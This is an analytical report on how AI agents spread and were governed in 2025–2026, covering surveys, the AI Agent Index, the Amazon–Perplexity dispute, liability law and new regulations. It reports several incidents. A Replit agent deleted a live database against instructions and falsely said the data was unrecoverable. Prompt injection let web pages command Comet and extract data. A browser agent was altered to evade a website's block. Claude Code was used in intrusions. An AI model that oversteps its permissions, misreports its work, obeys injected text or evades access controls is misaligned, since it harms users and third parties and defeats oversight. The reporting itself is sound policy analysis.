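The report did not mention that customers might use agents to replace other software. In 2026, 32% of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. About 20% of respondents said operating costs, including the fees that model companies charge by volume of text, had constrained their use of AI.

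### Was 2025 the year of the agent?

In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". A year later, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that none of this had happened. He recalled that OpenAI's product chief had promised help with paperwork and hotel bookings. As a counterexample, he described ChatGPT agent spending fourteen minutes trying and failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. He also quoted Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who preferred to speak of the decade of the agent.

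Newport made an exception for coding agents, but complained that no equivalent of Claude Code had appeared for other kinds of work. He wrote that such tools had become adept at programming in "previous years". Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, however, so the best example of an agent doing real work came out in the same year that he said agents failed.

Hyperdimensional's December 2025 essay *Dice in the Air* had already made the opposite case. In it, a policy writer who had worked on the US government's AI Action Plan described the best coding agents as essentially autonomous software engineers. In a few weeks, they had done work for him that he would otherwise have had to pay people tens of thousands of dollars to do. He argued that coding well amounts to using a computer well, so the same agents could do a large share of all valuable computer work.

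The two accounts differ mainly over that last step. METR's finding that agents were far weaker at working through a screen than at software supports Newport's account. But an agent that can write a program to fetch and analyse data does not need the drop-down menu, and the essay's author used his agent this way. His argument holds for tasks that can be done with code, but not for those that can only be done through a website designed for people, which include many of the errands OpenAI had advertised.

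Agents did join the workforce in software, as Altman had forecast they "may", but there is little sign of a material change in companies' output. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 39% of respondents attributed some of their organisation's operating profit to AI, mostly less than 5% of it. In 2026, the share attributing any profit to AI was 37%. A company can produce more without earning more, but an effect large enough to justify the forecast should have shown up in those answers.

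### The five kinds of data

The 2024 report called for five kinds of data on how agents spread and what they do to the economy. It compared collecting these data to monitoring a river for pollutants as well as inspecting the factories upstream.

**Labour effects.** McKinsey's data at the end of 2025 were mostly forecasts, with 32% of respondents expecting AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 14% of respondents at organisations using AI said it had contributed to a workforce decline, and two-thirds saw little or no change. The forecasts were too high in every business function, yet 39% expected a decline in the following year. The survey asked about AI in general, so the results don't separate the effect of agents from that of chatbots, and they are based on managers' estimates rather than counts of layoffs.

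Data on business adoption rates improved the most. McKinsey asked about agents in both years, which allows the comparison between large and small companies, and in 2026 it asked about coding agents separately. The report had also called for surveys of consumers, but McKinsey's survey does not cover them.

**Share of web traffic.** Toner and colleagues wanted to know what share of web traffic came from agents, to the extent that agents could be distinguished from people. Product design has made the two harder to tell apart. Operator ran in a browser separate from the user's, so a website had some chance of recognising it. Atlas worked in the user's browser, on sites where the user had already logged in, and could look much like the user. Most agents in the 2025 Index do not identify themselves by default, so counting those that do gives only a lower bound.

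**Usage reported by developers.** The launch announcements of 2024 and 2025 name customers and set quotas but give no figures for actual use. OpenAI's remark about what people asked Operator to do is the kind of information the CSET report called for, but it included no numbers. The OpenAI and Google figures that Naam used in 2026 cover only the companies' own staff, who may use agents quite differently from other people.

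**Automation of AI research.** The report singled out AI companies' use of agents in their own research because some people considered it an especially disruptive application. In February 2025, Anthropic called Claude Code indispensable to its own team for testing, debugging and reorganising code, but did not measure how much faster the work went. CSET held a separate workshop on the subject and published the findings in January 2026 as *When AI Builds AI*. The participants disagreed about how far AI could take over AI research, and the companies hold most of the evidence that could settle the question.

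## Governance: identification, control, liability and the policy responses of 2025

Toner and colleagues based the 2024 report's guardrails, the technical and legal measures meant to limit harm from agents, on four goals besides supporting innovation. Visibility means being able to find out who is using an agent, and where, why and how. Control means keeping the agent's actions safe and appropriate. Trustworthiness means that the agent acts as its user intends. Security and privacy mean that nobody hijacks the agent or misuses the data it holds.

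The workshop participants identified features that developers could build to meet these goals. An agent could identify itself, log its actions, stop on command, undo its mistakes and ask before doing anything risky. Most of these features belong in the scaffolding or in the services an agent connects to. The participants paid less attention to training the model itself, which seemed able to reduce bad behaviour but not eliminate it.

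Visibility can conflict with privacy. A log of everything an agent did lets an investigator reconstruct an accident, but it also records the user's messages, errands and purchases. The report compares this with how online platforms find known images of child abuse. The platforms match a digital fingerprint of each photo against a database, so no employee has to look at the photos, but the platform still needs unencrypted copies. According to the report, the loss of privacy would depend on how developers built such systems. The report leaves open who should see agents' logs and when.

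### What developers document

The 2025 AI Agent Index shows how many of these features developers had publicly described by the end of that year. Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates and kept 30: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents. They looked for 45 pieces of public information about each, such as its price and emergency stop, but did not test how the agents behaved.

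| Guardrail | What the Index found among 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Telling people they are dealing with an AI | 21 have no documented default disclosure |
| Identifying the agent to websites | 7 publish stable identifiers and address ranges; 1 signs its requests |
| Stopping the agent | 20 document a way to pause or stop it |
| Showing what the agent did | 10 provide detailed traces of its actions |
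| Resisting prompt injection | 7 document defences |
| Testing the whole agent for safety | 4 have their own system card, a developer's account of risks and tests |
| Outside testing | 23 have no public information about it |

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, for a total of 240 entries across the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no information for 135 of them. The share of empty entries was highest for business platforms, at 66%, and lowest for chat applications, at 44%. Only Claude Code had information in all eight fields.

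An empty entry doesn't prove that a guardrail is missing. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they found no public information and "None" only when they had confirmed that something was absent. A developer may include a stop button without mentioning it, or run safety tests and keep the results private. A documented stop button may also fail when someone needs it. Still, undisclosed tests do little for visibility, because a hospital choosing between two agents can't compare results that neither developer publishes.

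The business platforms may have larger gaps partly because responsibility for their agents is divided. One company supplies the model, another supplies the platform, and a customer decides what the agent may do. HubSpot's platform, for example, requires human approval of actions by default, but customers can set up agents that run in the background without approval. Nobody is well placed to test the whole agent, because the platform company can't foresee every use and the customer can't inspect the model.

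### Identification and the dispute over Amazon's store

Toner and colleagues expected that, without regulation, the services agents need to access would probably shape how agents identify themselves. Most software that visits a website identifies itself with a user-agent string, a short text that any other program can copy. Six of the 30 agents in the Index use strings like Chrome's, so they look like human visitors.

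A digital signature is much harder to fake. The developer publishes a public key, the agent signs each request with the matching private key, and the website uses the public key to check the signature. A valid signature shows which developer's agent is visiting, but not whether the user approved a purchase or whether the agent will behave well. ChatGPT agent was the only agent in the Index to sign its requests.

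Engineers are now trying to make signing a common standard. In June 2026, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) described a system that would let websites verify automated visitors. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which screens traffic for websites, and Major works at Google. By September, their text had become a working-group draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The design starts from what websites need to know, which fits the forecast.

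Amazon's dispute with Perplexity shows why a developer might still prefer to hide its agent. Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not enter the Amazon store. A user-agent string announcing the agent would have let Amazon block it, and Perplexity chose not to use one. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet designed to evade it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity altered the string knowingly. In a cease-and-desist letter that October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of intentionally evading identification and putting customers' data at risk, and it sued in November.

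A federal court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026. The court reasoned that Comet needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the injunction and then overturned it on 4 August.

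Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers, as the federal anti-hacking statute requires. Comet runs on the user's machine. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions from them, but those servers never connect to Amazon's. In the court's view, the user accesses Amazon's store, using the assistant as a tool. Amazon's reading of the statute might also have exposed customers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

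Smith stressed that the ruling covered only these facts and set no general rules for agents. ChatGPT agent, for example, runs on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, so the reasoning about Comet might not protect it. The ruling also left Amazon free to control access through its terms of service.

Amazon has since relied on those terms. On 10 September, the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Perplexity out, MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details.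 Meta says that Muse can't see passwords.

Amazon probably has motives besides security. Amazon sells its own AI agents, and Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, described the block as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship when agents do the shopping. Smith found Amazon's evidence of a security threat weak. Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce the risks, according to Perplexity, and none of the expert's examples involved Amazon's store.

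The forecast has therefore held up better for the design of standards than for agents' behaviour. Toner and colleagues did not discuss what happens when website operators want agents to identify themselves in order to block them. An agent may then keep access by disguising itself that it would lose by identifying itself. Signing will probably spread fastest where websites admit agents that sign.

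### An accident, a weakness and two intrusions

The 2024 report warned of more serious accidents and easier misuse, and examples of both appeared in 2025. In July, the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database of records on more than 1,200 executives, though he had told it to make no changes. The agent also wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating test databases from live ones. The data could be restored, so reversibility, one of the report's guardrails, limited the damage. But access control failed, because the agent could delete live data it didn't need to touch.

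Browser agents have a weakness that is harder to repair, called prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in a web page, message or file as instructions. The user's request and the page's contents both reach the model as text, and the model can't reliably tell which to obey. Staufer and colleagues found documented weaknesses of this kind in two of the five browser agents. One was Comet, where researchers showed in 2025 that malicious text on a page could work as a command and that a crafted link could extract data from connected services. Toner and colleagues had advised that agents check outside instructions with the user before acting on them, but Comet carried on by itself once it had started, and users couldn't easily intervene.

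In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the hacking campaign that CSET later cited. It said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. It estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people made a handful of important decisions. The agent invented some of its findings, which slowed the attackers. These figures come from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used, and it published little that outsiders could check.

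Anthropic discovered the campaign by monitoring its own service, a measure the 2024 report had recommended. Monitoring that can detect attackers also lets a company see what its other customers are doing, which is the trade-off the report described. If the attackers had run an open model on their own computers, no company would have been monitoring their use of it.

Logs can help an investigation only if the company that holds them reports the incident. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

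### Who is liable

US law already offers several ways to make someone pay for harm that an agent causes:

- Negligence makes people liable for injuries that result from their failure to take reasonable care.
- Strict liability applies even to those who took care, mainly in abnormally dangerous activities such as using explosives.
- Product liability makes commercial sellers answer for injuries from defects that a product had when they sold it.
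- Agency law can make a principal, such as an employer, liable for what an agent, such as an employee, does on the principal's behalf.

The 2024 report records a disagreement among its authors about agency law. At least one thought it suited the relationship between an AI system and its user, while at least one other had reservations. In its favour, courts have long experience of cases in which one party acts for another. The main difficulty is identifying the principal. The user is the obvious candidate when an agent follows an instruction to book the wrong flight, but less so when it does something the user never asked for. Workshop participants considered naming several principals, such as the user and the developers of the application and the model, but their wishes may conflict.

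Many legal tests depend on what someone knew or could have foreseen. If courts hold that an AI system has no state of mind, some readings of agency law would also free the people behind it from liability, because there would be no wrongdoing for them to answer for.

California's AB 316, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it or share the blame with others. AB 316 covers AI in general, but the argument it bars is most tempting when an agent has acted alone. The law doesn't settle how a court should divide the blame between developer and user.

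In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court applied agency law to a company that sells AI, rather than to an AI agent. Derek Mobley says that Workday's screening software discriminated against him when he applied for jobs. In July 2024 the judge allowed him to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers who used its software. In May 2025 she let his age discrimination claim go forward as a collective action for other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated, but the case suggests that companies that sell AI may share liability with their customers when they take over a task from them, such as rejecting applicants.

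The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and to prove that an AI system had caused their injury. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, treats software as a product and does not require victims to prove negligence. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Neither text has separate rules for agents. The revised directive lets only individuals claim and excludes data used for professional purposes, so a company could not use it to claim compensation if an agent deleted its database.

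The CSET report expected courts to apply existing law, and so far they have. The Ninth Circuit applied a 1984 statute to a browser agent, and the court in *Mobley* used ordinary agency principles. Neither case produced a final judgment on harm that an agent had caused. The report also expected common industry practice to influence negligence cases, which remains untested, and the Index suggests a problem with it. If few developers publish safety tests of their agents, a defendant who published none can point out that its competitors did the same. A court could still find that the whole industry had been careless.

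### Rules for frontier models in 2025

Most new safety rules in 2025 applied to the models inside agents. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. It does not regulate agents as a separate category, but its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escapes its developer's control. The threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so the Replit accident falls far below it.

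The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also about models. It is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and lists loss of control and cyberattacks among the risks to assess. Developers have to consider which tools a model can use and how closely people oversee it. Those factors cover much of what makes a system agentic, but the duties fall on the company that supplies the model, not on one that builds an agent with it.

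The US AI Action Plan, also from July 2025, recommended that federal agencies remove regulations that hinder AI and invest in ways to evaluate it. The recommendation on evaluation matches the 2024 report's call for better measurement. The plan has no section on agents and places no duties on their developers.

A company that builds an agent on someone else's model could therefore fall outside most of these rules, as could a developer whose agent causes many small losses. The 2024 report had described such losses as hard to handle through lawsuits.

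### First steps specific to agents

Governments began to address agents directly in 2026. In January, Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data before deployment, to make particular people accountable for it, and to require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. It also warns that people who approve too many requests may stop reading them. These recommendations closely resemble the 2024 report's guardrails, but the framework is voluntary.

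The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. It supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST also asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents and authorise their actions. The 2024 report expected a similar approach in the absence of regulation, with a government agency helping industry agree on standards but not imposing them.

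The draft SAFE AI Act would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). That would help in the cases that agency law handles worst, where an agent does something its user never wanted and a third party bears the loss. Developers could no longer leave users to pay for all the damage, and would have a stronger reason to test agents before selling them. As of 4 December 2026, the act was still a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer.
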